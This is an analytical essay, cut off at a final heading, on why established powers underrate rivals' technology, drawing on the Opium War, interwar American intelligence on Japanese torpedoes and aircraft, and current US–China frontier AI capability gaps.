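# Why established powers underrate disruptive foreign technology, and what it implies for AI

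## What does it mean for a state to underrate a foreign technology?

States that lead in a field of technology have repeatedly misjudged what their rivals could build. Historians and political scientists study these errors as a form of strategic surprise, a subject that long centred on sudden attacks such as Pearl Harbor and now also covers weapons, satellites and artificial intelligence (AI). Governments want to know how good a rival's technology is, how soon it will improve, and what it will change. Analysts often answer in an intelligence estimate, a formal written judgement of a foreign capability or intention, often with a probable date.

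An answer can be right on one of these points and badly wrong on another. When American officials discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962, the existence of such missiles was no news to them. The surprise, as Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, point out, was that Moscow had dared to put them within range of the continental United States. So it helps to sort the errors before looking for their causes. The state that makes them is usually an established power, meaning one that leads, or believes it leads, in the field where the rival is advancing. It can fail in four ways:

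- *Not seeing.* The rival has the technology and the government does not know it. Soviet MiG-15 jets appeared over Korea in November 1950 and shocked American leaders, who had not thought the Soviet Union able to build them.
- *Estimating wrongly.* The government knows of the programme but misjudges its quality, its date or its effects. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before American analysts expected it.
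- *Being warned and not acting.* Soviet officials had said publicly that they would launch a satellite, yet the United States reorganised its research effort only after Sputnik was in orbit in 1957.
- *Adopting late.* The government understands the technology and its own forces are slow to take it up. Every army that fought in the First World War could have learned to combine tanks with aircraft, but the German army did it first.

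Better spying might fix the first failure but would do nothing for the last, which depends on a state's adoption capacity, meaning the money and organisational flexibility it needs to put a new military technology to use. Different people are also to blame for different failures. Langan Riekhof and Lin complain that reviews of past surprises dwell on failures of warning, which lets policymakers deflect attention from their own inaction.

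The MiG-15 shows how one episode can contain several failures. In *The Danger of Technological Surprise*, the US Army historian Con Crane describes a failure of technical intelligence, but behind it was a belief that the Soviet Union and its allies lacked the skill to make such an aircraft. Congressional hearings later pointed to captured German scientists and imported British engines. Within a year the jets had forced American bombers to stop flying by day, and the United States was taking back 60 F-86 fighters it had sold to Canada. The MiGs also stopped American aircraft from watching the Chinese border, which helped Chinese armies cross it and force a long American retreat. A committee of the US National Academies has said more generally that a new technology can make strategic, doctrinal or political surprise possible.

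### Technological surprise

In their paper for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, Langan Riekhof and Lin define a strategic technological surprise as a technological development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. From a review of past cases they draw four criteria: who causes the surprise, who suffers it, how much it disrupts, and whether it calls for a response. They call their framework provisional.

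Who causes a surprise matters because a capability that the United States has had for years may still upset its plans once an adversary has it. In most of the cases studied, whoever caused the surprise meant harm, but Ukraine's resistance in 2022 surprised its own European allies, who had not taken account of its preparations since 2014. Some technological surprises have no perpetrator.

The definition also requires a decision maker responsible for the policy in question. A case still counts if specialists saw the technology coming, as most AI researchers did before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It also counts if leaders were warned, because they may still be unprepared if the warning came too early, the event seemed improbable, something else was more urgent, or the experts' message did not suit their agenda.

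To count as disruptive, a development must overturn the existing balance or standard practices of at least one domain. Weapons of mass destruction are the clearest case, since their existence alone makes adversaries rework their plans and alliances.

If a surprise is strategic only when it requires a response in the form of a major policy change, then policymakers' reactions help to determine what counts. Langan Riekhof and Lin accept this, calling it "a somewhat discretionary decision". On a strict reading, a government that dismisses a rival's advance has suffered no strategic surprise, because it made no major response, yet dismissing an advance is one of the errors most worth studying. Lists of famous surprises will therefore lean towards those that caused an uproar. Most of the difficulty goes away if "requires a response" refers to what the situation called for rather than what the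 government did, but judging that depends on hindsight.

Surprise can come at any point in a technology's life. Langan Riekhof and Lin distinguish six categories of surprise, and a single case may fall under several.

| Category | What catches decision makers unprepared | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | A discovery overturns accepted science | Prions (1982), infectious agents that challenged the view that replication needs DNA or RNA |
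| Timing | A technology arrives at an unexpected date | The first Soviet atomic test |
| Novel application | People put a technology to a use its designers never intended | Hobby quadcopter drones that spot artillery targets and drop grenades in Ukraine |
| Diffusion and adoption | A technology spreads faster or more widely than norms and standards can follow | Smartphones, which brought banking and identification to countries without modern infrastructure |
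| Secondary effects | Consequences appear much later, often in another field | Asbestos, a useful industrial material that causes cancer |
| Compounding effects | Several technologies or social changes combine | The internet, once personal computers and smartphones gave the public access to it |

Much of this has little to do with rival states. The categories of timing, application and diffusion bear most directly on them. Langan Riekhof and Lin think the emergence of a technology is now less likely to come as a surprise, because academic papers, patents and commercial activity give ample early notice. They see more danger in unplanned uses and slow systemic effects. The Hoover Institution, in its summary of the paper, likewise says that warnings tend to exist in the open record well before the surprise. Some of that is hindsight, since it is easy to pick out the papers that mattered once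 the event has happened. Langan Riekhof and Lin themselves call sorting the data the fundamental challenge.

### Why some technologies are easy to underrate

A disruptive technology undercuts the methods that give a leading state its advantage, often while still performing worse by that state's usual measures. For example, a quadcopter is far inferior to a fighter jet in speed, range and payload, but it lets a small infantry unit do its own reconnaissance and drop small munitions. A state that judges the quadcopter by the standards it uses for fighter jets will rate it poorly.

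The defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich uses "disruptive" more broadly, for any innovation, including the leader's own, that upsets military doctrine or makes existing weapons obsolete. *Military Innovation on the Global Stage* (Overy, 2024), a review of Krepinevich's work, gives American precision weapons as the main recent example. They made up 10 per cent of the missiles and bombs that US forces used in the 1991 Gulf War but did some 85 per cent of the damage. By the 2003 war they made up 60 per cent of those used, and China and Russia have since followed. Overy also describes innovations that disappointed, so a government that doubts a rival's new weapon is sometimes right. Britain's supposedly transformative new battleships fought an indecisive battle at Jutland in 1916, and Russia's drones and hypersonic missiles did not spare it a war of attrition in Ukraine, fought with infantry, artillery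 and tanks.

Mirror-imaging is the assumption that a rival will have the same methods, constraints and timetable as one's own country. An analyst who knows what kind of factory a project needed at home will look for the same kind abroad and, finding none, report that the rival has made no progress. Armed forces try to counter this with red teams, groups that play the adversary in an exercise. Langan Riekhof and Lin warn that these fail when the players know too little about the other side's mindset and culture, because they then act as they themselves would.

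Strategic warning is notice that a rival is likely to do something, but not exactly when or how. Before the Tet Offensive of 1968, American analysts had evidence of a Communist build-up in South Vietnam but did not expect a major attack during the Tet holiday. Ministers can easily put off acting on this kind of warning because it gives them no date by which they must spend money on a response.

Status-quo bias is a preference for the existing option or belief beyond what the evidence or payoffs justify. Keeping an old weapon is therefore not a bias if the new one does not yet work. Langan Riekhof and Lin observe that the most deeply embedded assumptions are the hardest to notice because they do not feel like assumptions.

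Some of those assumptions concern one's own side. In the early 2000s, Crane watched a US Army exercise in which American forces were in great danger until a new family of equipment, the Future Combat Systems, arrived and rescued them. The planners had assumed it would have every capability its contractors and managers promised. The programme ended in 2009 without delivering those capabilities. Judging whether a rival is behind requires comparing it with one's own side, so a government that overrates itself can get the answer wrong even if it assesses the rival correctly.

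### Frontier AI and who can inspect it

In AI, the technology a state has to judge is a model, a computer program that has learned from data how to turn inputs into outputs. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so the models that qualify change as the field advances. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 instead uses a fixed threshold, which may not cover the same models. It applies the term to foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks, if their training took more than 10^26 computing operations, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains.

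The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines compute in its glossary as the chips, software and data centres that developers need to build and run AI systems. The United States has tried to hold China back on compute through export controls, which are legal limits on selling goods abroad. These controls restrict China's access to advanced chips and the tools for making them.

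An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Most are not fully open source, since the developer withholds the training data and methods. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses that a company can open a closed model later but cannot recall it once it is open.

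The United States leads China in AI by months. The usual measure is capability lag, the time between the leader's model reaching a level of performance and a rival's model matching it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level that an American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier. In the spring, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models, put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

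Even for a single model, the size of the gap depends on the test. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it claimed performance comparable to the best American models, and *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (Axios, 2026) reported alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington. By Raschka's general index, the model was 95 days behind when its weights came out. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, places it significantly below the leading models in its ability to carry out cyberattacks. It scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American systems, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Both findings can be true, because a general index can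 hide a weakness that a defence ministry would care about, and a preliminary test of hacking does not show how good a model is at everything else. Scores can also mislead if a model has seen the questions in training, so some testers use held-out benchmarks, whose questions they keep private.

All of these figures describe models that companies have released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), companies typically use their most capable systems internally for weeks or months before the public sees them, with little outside scrutiny. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds that companies have no standard procedure for reporting on such models, so policymakers cannot properly assess the risks. This weakens the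 view that a technology's emergence is now unlikely to come as a surprise, because an advance that stays inside a company for three months leaves no paper or patent for anyone to scan.

Every government therefore judges the most advanced AI partly from outside, including the government of the country that makes it. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October, Conner still could not establish which models the framework covers, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Washington and Beijing also have unequal access to each other's models. American testers can download the strongest open-weight Chinese models and examine them for as long as they like, but the leading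 American models are closed, so Chinese officials have to work from whatever access the companies allow.

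## Why was Qing China unprepared for British naval power?

In 1839 Qing officials at Canton (Guangzhou) seized the opium that British merchants were bringing into China, and Britain responded with force. The Qing dynasty, which had ruled China since 1644, was the greatest land power in Asia, but it lost the First Opium War (1839–42) badly. In the Treaty of Nanjing it gave up Hong Kong, opened four more ports to trade and paid an indemnity. The usual explanation is that China's rulers were so sure of their superiority that they did not notice Britain becoming dangerous. Its proponents mainly cite a letter that an emperor wrote in 1793.

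### The letter to George III

In 1793 Lord Macartney led a British embassy to ask the Qianlong emperor for diplomatic relations and wider trade. The emperor refused. Qianlong's *Letter to George III, 1793* treats the visit as homage and credits the king with a "humble desire to partake of the benefits of our civilisation". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Early Encounters with the West* quotes the letter's best-known line, "I set no value on objects strange or ingenious", and remarks that in hindsight the meeting looks like self-deception and hubris.

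The historian Henrietta Harrison, in *The Qianlong Emperor's Letter to George III*, argues that this reading gets the emperor's reaction wrong. Until the 1990s historians relied on 47 Chinese documents about the embassy, which archivists in Beijing had edited in 1928. A collection published in 1996 has more than 600, and most of those written after the refusal concern defence. Macartney had asked for much more than free trade, including lower taxes, an island in the Zhoushan group off the east coast, and land near Canton. After rejecting all this, the emperor warned his coastal governors that "England is stronger and fiercer than the other countries in the Western Ocean". He told them to prepare their forts and plan how to keep the British off Zhoushan and the islands near Macao. Customs officials at Canton were to stop their clerks extorting money and avoid even the smallest rise in duties,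 so the merchants would have no excuse for trouble.

Harrison argues that a security scare became a story about manners because the archivists, who belonged to the generation that overthrew the Qing in the 1911 revolution, chose documents that showed the dynasty as passive and obsessed with ritual. They printed three of the eight documents about the kowtow, the prostration expected of envoys, and ended with the letter to the king. The selection was partly accidental, because much of the emperor's secret correspondence on defence lay in archives they had not yet opened. But they did have the order to the coastal governors, and they left it out. The letter had been little known until 1914, when Edmund Backhouse and J. O. P. Bland translated it in a best-selling history of the Qing court. In 1954 Deng Siyu and John K. Fairbank put a shortened version, without the main British demands, into a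 textbook that British and American students used for decades.

Harrison argues convincingly that Qianlong saw Britain as a threat, but it is less clear whether he understood British weapons. His orders dealt with islands, forts and customs duties, and Harrison accepts that his court knew very little detail about British expansion. His officials staged parades to impress the departing embassy, but British accounts criticise the artillery on show. Qianlong was interested in foreign machines and owned a huge collection of European clockwork and astronomical instruments. He also could not have foreseen how far the Napoleonic Wars would transform Britain. His letter to George III is therefore weak evidence that arrogance blinded the court in 1793, and no evidence of what officials believed in 1839.

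### What Canton knew and Beijing did not

The Canton system restricted Western merchants to trading at one port through a small group of licensed Chinese merchants, and barred them from approaching Qing officials directly. The Chinese who knew most about Britain were therefore traders, interpreters and customs staff who worked far from the capital and depended on the trade for their living.

Even so, warnings about Britain were available in Canton. A survey of the province's coastal defences, compiled in 1838, reprinted Qianlong's instructions on the British threat. The customs gazetteer of 1839 included another of his letters, in which he stressed the importance of not letting the English seize an island. In July 1840 British forces took Zhoushan, the place he had named. By then, the failure was in not acting on a warning that had been on file for 47 years.

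British residents also argued openly for attacking China. According to *Merchants of War and Peace*, a history of how the traders came to favour war, such arguments appeared in most issues of their newspaper, the *Canton Register*, from late 1834. Lin Zexu, the commissioner whom the emperor sent to Canton in 1839 to end the opium trade, had done more than any other official to collect foreign information, and had English-language newspapers translated for him. Yet on the eve of the war he wrote that the British would surely not attack (Lawson 2018, *Mao Haijian and the Beginning of the End of Dynastic China*).

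Before the war with Britain, the Qing government did not recognise British India as a credible threat. The historian Matthew Mosca attributes this to the way the empire divided up its foreign affairs. It dealt with each foreign country through a single frontier, and the officials on each frontier had their own sources and vocabulary. Officials in Tibet heard of a people called the Pileng who ruled Bengal, while those at Canton dealt with the Yingjili, and both names referred to the British. Qing terms for the geography of India had become more standard by the eve of the war, according to a review of Mosca's book, *From Frontier Policy to Foreign Policy* (2014), but officials only later took a comprehensive view of how the frontiers were connected.

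That mistake had military consequences. According to a Hoover Institution essay on the war, China underestimated Britain's ability to supply and reinforce its expedition from its colonies in South and South-East Asia. An official who thought of the British as a few ships from a remote island would have expected them to run out of men and supplies. Mosca's account also fits the evidence better than simple ignorance does. Harrison cites his finding that eighteenth-century officials knew they belonged to a global trading system in which Britain and Russia were important. They kept the one-frontier rule because it was built into the dynasty's institutions.

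### Guns, powder and steam

Britain fought with nearly 20,000 troops and three dozen modern warships, by the Hoover Institution's count. The Qing had 800,000 soldiers on paper but mobilised only about 100,000, in batches that often took months to assemble. The British, whose ships' guns outranged the shore batteries, moved up and down the coast looking for weak points. Steam made this easier. The best-known British steamer, the East India Company's iron paddle ship *Nemesis*, sat so high in the water that it could enter rivers and shallow channels where large warships could not follow. It could also tow sailing ships when the wind failed.

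Tonio Andrade's *The Gunpowder Age*, in an extract republished by Weapons and Warfare, describes the gap in detail:

- *Cannon.* Qing guns were of a seventeenth-century European type, and many of those in the coastal forts were that old themselves. They were heavier and slower to load than British guns and wasted powder. An anonymous British observer reported in 1836 that crews lashed them with rattan to solid blocks of wood, so that they could hardly aim at anything except what was straight ahead.
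- *Powder.* The same observer found Chinese gunpowder coarse, uneven and liable to spoil.
- *Small arms.* Between 60 and 70 per cent of the infantry's weapons were traditional ones such as lances, swords and bows. The standard musket was the matchlock, which the soldier fired with a burning cord. British troops had flintlocks and were changing to percussion caps, which needed no outside spark. William Hutcheon Hall, who commanded the *Nemesis*, noticed that a wounded matchlock man could set fire to the powder spilt on his own clothes.
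- *Drill.* Musketeers in Beijing seem to have practised only about five times a month, and their exercises had become largely ceremonial.

Andrade argues that this gap was recent. China and Europe had roughly equal military strength between about 1550 and 1700, and Chinese forces with guns defeated both the Dutch and the Russians in the seventeenth century, according to Bookish Asia's review of his book. Andrade also found that the two regions went to war at similar rates from about 1300 to 1750, according to Reed College, but then China entered a "great Qing peace" while European states kept fighting each other. Peace left Chinese commanders with little reason to pay for new weapons, and the court had reasons to restrict them, because armed subjects might rebel. In 1778 Qianlong rebuked a governor for training militia to use firearms. Andrade gives Europe's tradition of experimental science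 as much weight in his explanation as the Qing peace.

The period was not entirely peaceful. The White Lotus rebellion, around the turn of the century, cost the government 120 million taels of silver and drew in more than 117,000 regular troops. But fighting rebels did not teach the Qing what a modern fleet could do. Neither did fighting the Zunghars, a Central Asian people of perhaps 600,000 whom Qianlong's armies destroyed in the 1750s. Their weapons were not very advanced. If Andrade is right, confidence in Qing arms was reasonable in 1700 but badly out of date by 1839, and none of the wars in between had tested it.

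### Victories that never happened

Fighting the British did not correct the court's estimates, because the emperor was told of victories while his troops were losing. The historian Mao Haijian, who worked through the imperial archives, shows this in the excerpt that Lawson introduces. He follows the reports of Yishan, the general whom the Daoguang emperor sent to Canton to defeat the British. By 26 May 1841 the British had surrounded the city and Yishan's troops had raised the white flag. That day Yishan wrote to the emperor claiming a list of victories, including a steamship sunk and a three-masted warship burned. The emperor wrote "very good" and "heartening" on the report.

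Yishan then agreed to pay the British six million yuan to leave. In his next report, on 4 June, he claimed that British officers had come to the city wall, taken off their hats, thrown down their weapons and begged for trade to resume. He described the ransom as repayment of debts that Chinese merchants owed the British. The emperor believed him and allowed trade again, reasoning that the foreigners had been disciplined. On 28 July he ordered reinforcements to withdraw from the coast. Within a month the British had captured the port of Xiamen.

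Fear explains much of this false reporting. Because the court knew so little about British strength, it blamed defeats on cowardice or incompetence, and the penalty for negligence was death. A commander who told the truth about British guns would have seemed to be making excuses. Lin Zexu had been honest about the most important things and was on his way into exile. Qishan, another mostly honest official, was awaiting a trial that would end in a death sentence. Yishan, whose account was false, received honours. He also recommended 554 of his men for rewards, which gave most of the officials in Canton a reason to protect his story. Each false report left the court more ignorant and less likely to believe the next honest one.

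Mao more broadly criticises autocracy and the isolation of Qing officials from the world, and he began the work in the relatively liberal China of the 1980s. That outlook may colour his conclusions, but the case against Yishan rests on the general's own reports. False reporting explains why the court learned so little during the war, but not why China was unprepared at the start, before any general had a defeat to hide. Arrogance also played a part. Yishan could get away with a story of kneeling barbarians because it was what the emperor expected to hear.

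### Wei Yuan's lessons

Some Chinese officials did understand what had happened. In the 1840s, the scholar-official Wei Yuan used material that Lin had gathered to compile a large geography of foreign countries. He concluded that China lacked the technical and tactical knowledge to fight Western forces, and that its diplomacy was just as weak. The Asia Society summarises his argument that China might have found support from the Americans or the French, but its officials knew too little about international politics to try. *Dilemmas, Dilemmas* (Jamison, 2026) translates his best-known advice as "study foreign techniques in order to control the foreigners".

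The government did not take this up on any significant scale until the 1860s. By then it had lost a second war, in which British and French troops entered Beijing and burned the emperor's Summer Palace. A navy yard at Fuzhou followed in 1867. Andrade attributes the delay to the first defeat being too small a shock to force deep reform, and Bookish Asia agrees. The British observer of 1836 had predicted that one good blow would make the whole empire totter, but it lasted another seventy years after that defeat. In the 1850s the Taiping rebels were a far greater danger to the dynasty than any foreign fleet, so putting the navy second was a defensible choice, though a damaging one. Jamison shows that even after the navy received funding, the examination system rewarded knowledge of the classics over technical skill until 1905, one of several institutional obstacles to using the new ships well.

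### Japan, which was told

The Tokugawa shogunate, which ruled Japan, also kept foreigners at a distance, but it regularly got news from the Dutch, who traded at Nagasaki. Matsukata explains that when the Opium War broke out, the Dutch colonial government in Batavia (now Jakarta) began preparing special reports for the shogunate at the highest level. These reports continued from 1840 to 1857, according to the University of Tokyo's *Tell us of the Opium War* (2013). They covered only the war at first, then other countries as well from 1846.

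Since 1825 the shogunate had required its officials to drive foreign ships away by force. When it learned of China's defeat, writes Kitaoka, it repealed the order and told them to supply visiting ships with fuel and water instead. The shogunate treated critics no better than the Qing court did. A few years earlier it had punished the scholar Takano Chōei for warning that expulsion could bring serious trouble with foreign powers. But the Dutch reports described another country's defeat, so no Japanese commander's life depended on hiding it.

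In 1844 King Willem II of the Netherlands sent the shogunate a letter that cited the Opium War and urged Japan to open itself to trade. According to the history wiki Samurai Archives, the shogunate refused and told the Dutch not to attempt formal diplomatic communication again. The Dutch later reported rumours that an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry was coming. The senior councillor, Abe Masahiro, shared the news with a few officials and lords, but the shogunate did not greatly strengthen its defences.

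Repealing an order takes no resources, but a navy takes money, shipyards and trained crews, and the shogunate had acquired none of these on the necessary scale in the eleven years since 1842. Good information had made Japan more careful but no stronger. Perry arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, in July 1853 with four warships. He returned the next year with a larger squadron, and the shogunate signed a treaty opening two ports. The comparison with China is imperfect, because Japan had already seen China lose, and Perry came to demand a treaty rather than to fight a war.

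## What did Western intelligence miss about Japanese weapons before 1941?

Within seventy years of Perry's arrival, Japan had the world's third-largest navy and the United States was planning for a war against it. American intelligence relied heavily on attachés, military officers posted to embassies to report on foreign armed forces. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the Philippines and British Malaya in December 1941, the quality of its aircraft shocked its opponents, even though American attachés had already inspected several of these aircraft and one had sat in the cockpit of the best known, the Zero fighter.

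### Which innovations attachés noticed

*Uncovering Ways of War* (Mahnken, 2002) uses formerly classified attaché reports to study how well American intelligence followed military innovation in Japan, Germany and Britain between the world wars. Earlier historians had mostly called the army and navy intelligence services ineffective. According to *A Balanced View of Military Intelligence during the Interwar Years* (Forest, 2003), the book's nine case studies show a mixed record. The attachés missed some innovations completely and described others accurately without understanding their significance. But information from Germany and Britain helped shape American tank forces, and officers who watched Japanese landings in China influenced the design of American landing craft.

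Mahnken draws three findings from these cases:

- Intelligence agencies are more inclined to monitor established weapons than to search for new ones.
- They pay more attention to technology and methods that have already proved themselves in war.
- They recognise an innovation more easily if their own forces are exploring it than if their forces have ignored or rejected it.

Nine cases can establish only tendencies. The third finding is the most useful in practice because it points governments to ideas their own engineers have given up on, such as the one behind Japan's best torpedo.

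### The oxygen torpedo

Most torpedoes of the period burned their fuel in compressed air. Air is mostly nitrogen, which does not burn and leaves a trail of bubbles. The Japanese Type 93 used compressed oxygen instead, so it went much farther and left almost no wake. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017) lists a range of 22 nautical miles at 35 knots or 12 at 50 knots, and a 1,080-pound warhead. American ships typically fired their torpedoes from within five miles. The British and American navies had also experimented with oxygen but largely dropped it because of the danger of explosion. Japanese engineers worked on the problem from the 1920s until 1935 and had several accidental explosions.

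In March 1937 the American naval attaché visited Japan's main torpedo school and asked whether the navy was considering anything larger than the standard 21-inch torpedo. The Japanese officers said a larger torpedo would be too cumbersome for destroyers and hurried their guests off to see a 21-inch one, according to Justin Pyke's *Blinded by the Rising Sun* (2016), a thesis based on the attachés' reports. Japanese warships had carried 24-inch torpedoes since the 1920s. The Americans believed the lie because it matched what they already thought.

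The Tides of History (2019), a history blog, describes a better source, a man whom the attaché Henri Smith-Hutton met at a Tokyo tennis club. The man's school was due to visit a Japanese destroyer, so Smith-Hutton taught him how to estimate the diameter of a torpedo. The man came back with a figure of perhaps 25 inches and said a sailor had boasted that the torpedoes ran on oxygen alone. Smith-Hutton reported this on 22 April 1940 and received no reply.

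The Office of Naval Intelligence passed the report to the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the navy's weapons. Cox explains that the Bureau dismissed it because it thought compressed oxygen was too dangerous to use and believed Japan could not have a more advanced torpedo than the United States. The first reason was at least an engineering judgement based on experience. But the Bureau did not know how good its own torpedoes were, because the navy never fired a production torpedo at a real target before the war. The submarine version ran about ten feet too deep and often failed to explode, and the destroyer version had most of the same faults.

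Naval intelligence did not accept until April 1943 that Japan had 24-inch torpedoes. It also underestimated how many of them Japanese ships carried. Japanese crews could reload their tubes in three to five minutes during a battle, while American destroyers had no spare torpedoes. The attaché reported the Japanese spares in 1940, but the navy's wartime handbook left them out for almost every Japanese ship. Pyke estimates that Japanese cruisers and destroyers could fire more than twice as many torpedoes in a battle as the Americans thought.

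### Aircraft that had to be copies

American observers in the 1920s correctly thought that Japan copied foreign aircraft. In 1919 the Japanese navy had owned 32 aircraft, all foreign. The Americans could easily check on Japan's progress, because the Navy Ministry answered the attaché's letters in full and visitors could question designers and workmen in the factories. Pyke puts Japan about six years behind the West at that time. Its engineers caught up during the 1930s, and by the end of the decade all the major combat aircraft in both its air services were Japanese designs. Japan had meanwhile closed its bases and factories to foreigners, almost completely once it went to war with China in 1937, and the Americans kept their old opinion.

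The G3M, a twin-engined naval bomber, appeared over China that year. American observers immediately took it for a copy of the German Junkers Ju 86, though it was a Japanese design and, by Pyke's account, better in every way. In July 1939 the naval attaché and both his assistants had an hour to inspect one at Haneda airport. They called it "a credit to Japanese manufacturing", but decided that it was a copy of a Heinkel with Junkers ailerons. They also failed to notice that it could carry torpedoes. American observers agreed that the G3M was a copy but never settled which German aircraft it was copied from. Their disagreement should have counted against the theory, since experts who spend an hour beside a real copy ought to be able to name the original.

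American information on the B5N, a carrier-based torpedo bomber, was much better. An assistant attaché photographed three of them over Yokohama in July 1939 and estimated their performance accurately, except for their speed, which he underestimated. In 1940 the Chinese captured an improved version intact, and the American attaché in Chungking (Chongqing) sent home accurate test results. Pyke considers the B5N by far the best aircraft of its kind in the world until mid-1942. None of the reports mentioned that it was a Japanese design.

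The Japanese navy's specification for the Zero, issued in October 1937, called for twice the range of any other fighter in the world. Japan had difficulty making powerful engines, so the designer, Horikoshi Jiro, saved weight by leaving out pilot armour and the self-sealing fuel tanks that reduce the risk of fire. In January 1941 the Japanese let an American assistant attaché sit in the cockpit at an exhibition, and he reported the aircraft's weight and engine power. Some of his readers accused him of putting the weight too low and the speed too high. American engineers could not understand why anyone would build so light a fighter. The Zero was exceptionally agile at low speed, but that July an American officer concluded, partly from a misread remark by a captured Japanese pilot, that it turned in a wide circle.

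Americans even attributed nonexistent Japanese aircraft to foreign designers. In November 1940 the naval attaché passed on a "reliable" report of a Zero with two engines, one pulling and one pushing, and traced the design to a Dutch Fokker. Another report described an imaginary dive bomber as a French design with German brakes. The belief that Japan copied its aircraft had become almost impossible to disprove, because Americans credited any good aircraft to the foreign company that had supposedly designed it.

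Some of the evidence for copying was real, such as the engines Japan still built under German licence. But a 1938 American report, written after the Chinese had tested a captured A5M, the Zero's predecessor, concluded that Japan was "independent of foreign supplies in building airplanes". Pyke found no other report that used a particular aircraft as evidence that Japan could design its own.

### Warships

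American estimates of the Japanese navy were moderately accurate throughout the period. Japan published its naval budgets, which were almost always truthful, so the Americans could count its ships and follow most of its construction. Their estimates were good for most battleships, which both navies used in similar ways, and worse for cruisers and destroyers, which Japan had designed for night torpedo attacks. Pyke's comparisons show how much the accuracy varied. The *Mogami* estimate comes from a 1941 book by William Puleston, a former director of naval intelligence, and the others come from US Navy records.

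| Ships | American estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| *Nagato*-class battleships | 25 knots (1936, from intercepted signals) | 25 knots |
| *Yamato*-class battleships | 45,000 tons, 16-inch guns (December 1944) | 64,000 tons, 18.1-inch guns |
| *Mogami*-class cruisers | 8,500 tons, 6-inch guns (1941) | Almost 13,000 tons, 8-inch guns |
| *Takao*-class cruisers | Eight 21-inch torpedo tubes (October 1942) | Sixteen 24-inch torpedo tubes |

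The error on the *Yamato* class came mostly from Japanese secrecy. The Japanese navy hid part of the ships' cost by budgeting for destroyers it never meant to build, and at Nagasaki it put up a warehouse to block the view from the American consulate. On the *Mogami* class, the Americans had the right information and rejected it. In April 1940, two weeks before the torpedo report, the attaché wrote that these cruisers had new 8-inch guns. The Bureau of Ordnance replied that the design could not carry their weight. It had some reason for doubt, because the first ship's welds had failed during trials in 1935, but Japan had since rebuilt the whole class.

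Officials in Washington also had good reason to distrust reports marked "reliable". Several of these described Japanese cruisers of about 17,000 tons with 11-inch guns. The US Navy ordered six large cruisers to counter them, although Japan had never designed such a ship.

### Racism, secrecy and habit

Before 1990 most historians blamed racism. John Dower, the best known of them, called Western assessments of Japan prejudice passed off as fact. Prejudice was common. In a popular 1939 book, Fletcher Pratt claimed that inner-ear defects made the Japanese poor pilots. Pyke finds nothing so crude in the classified reports on Japanese aviation, but a summary the navy prepared for Congress in 1927 called Japanese sailors "inferior in basic intelligence, education, and initiative" to Americans.

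Pyke nevertheless argues that secrecy was the main cause. Estimates of Japanese air power were accurate while Japan was open and got worse as it closed. Observers who no longer had evidence fell back on stereotypes and on what had been true in the 1920s. If racism had been decisive, reports from 1922 should have been as bad as those from 1938. Mahnken's German cases also count against racism as a general explanation. American intelligence had little success with German air doctrine or Germany's ballistic and cruise missiles, even though, as Forest reports, American attachés with close ties to German officers learned some well-kept secrets.

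The argument from timing shows that racism alone was not enough to ruin an estimate, but it does not show that secrecy alone was enough. Three officers spent an hour with the G3M and still identified it as a Heinkel, and the Bureau of Ordnance had the facts about the oxygen torpedo twenty months before Pearl Harbor. Secrecy explains why such evidence was rare, but the Americans rejected much of what they got because they believed Japan could not innovate. That belief began as a fair description of Japanese industry, and prejudice probably made it easier to keep.

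Other explanations include a shortage of attachés and of officers who knew Japanese. American army intelligence cut its staff from 282 officers at the end of the First World War to 44 by 1922, according to *Realistic Caution and Ambivalent Optimism*, a study of American assessments of Japan. The army and navy did not always share what they collected. The army never sent an aviation specialist to Tokyo, so infantry and artillery officers had to judge Japanese aircraft. The lack of a specialist must have made brief sightings harder to interpret, but the staff cuts came before some of the best air estimates, so they cannot explain the later decline.

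Mahnken's findings about familiar weapons explain the error about the torpedo well, since it used a method the US Navy had abandoned, but they do not explain the errors about aircraft. The US Navy was developing its own carrier fighters and torpedo bombers, and Japan had been using its new aircraft against China, so the second and third findings both suggest that American intelligence should have judged Japanese aircraft accurately. The assumption about copying explains these errors better.

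British estimates followed a similar pattern. Pyke credits the historian John Ferris with starting the move away from racism as a complete explanation. Ferris found many British estimates of the Japanese army strikingly accurate, but estimates of the branches that relied on advanced technology were less accurate. According to *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*, Ferris wrote in a later essay that the British increasingly missed Japan's progress in air power during the 1930s. If general contempt for the Japanese were the whole explanation, it should have lowered British opinion of their infantry as well. Douglas Ford puts more weight on contempt, and argues that secrecy and the lack of any previous fighting against Japan made it worse.

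### What the errors cost

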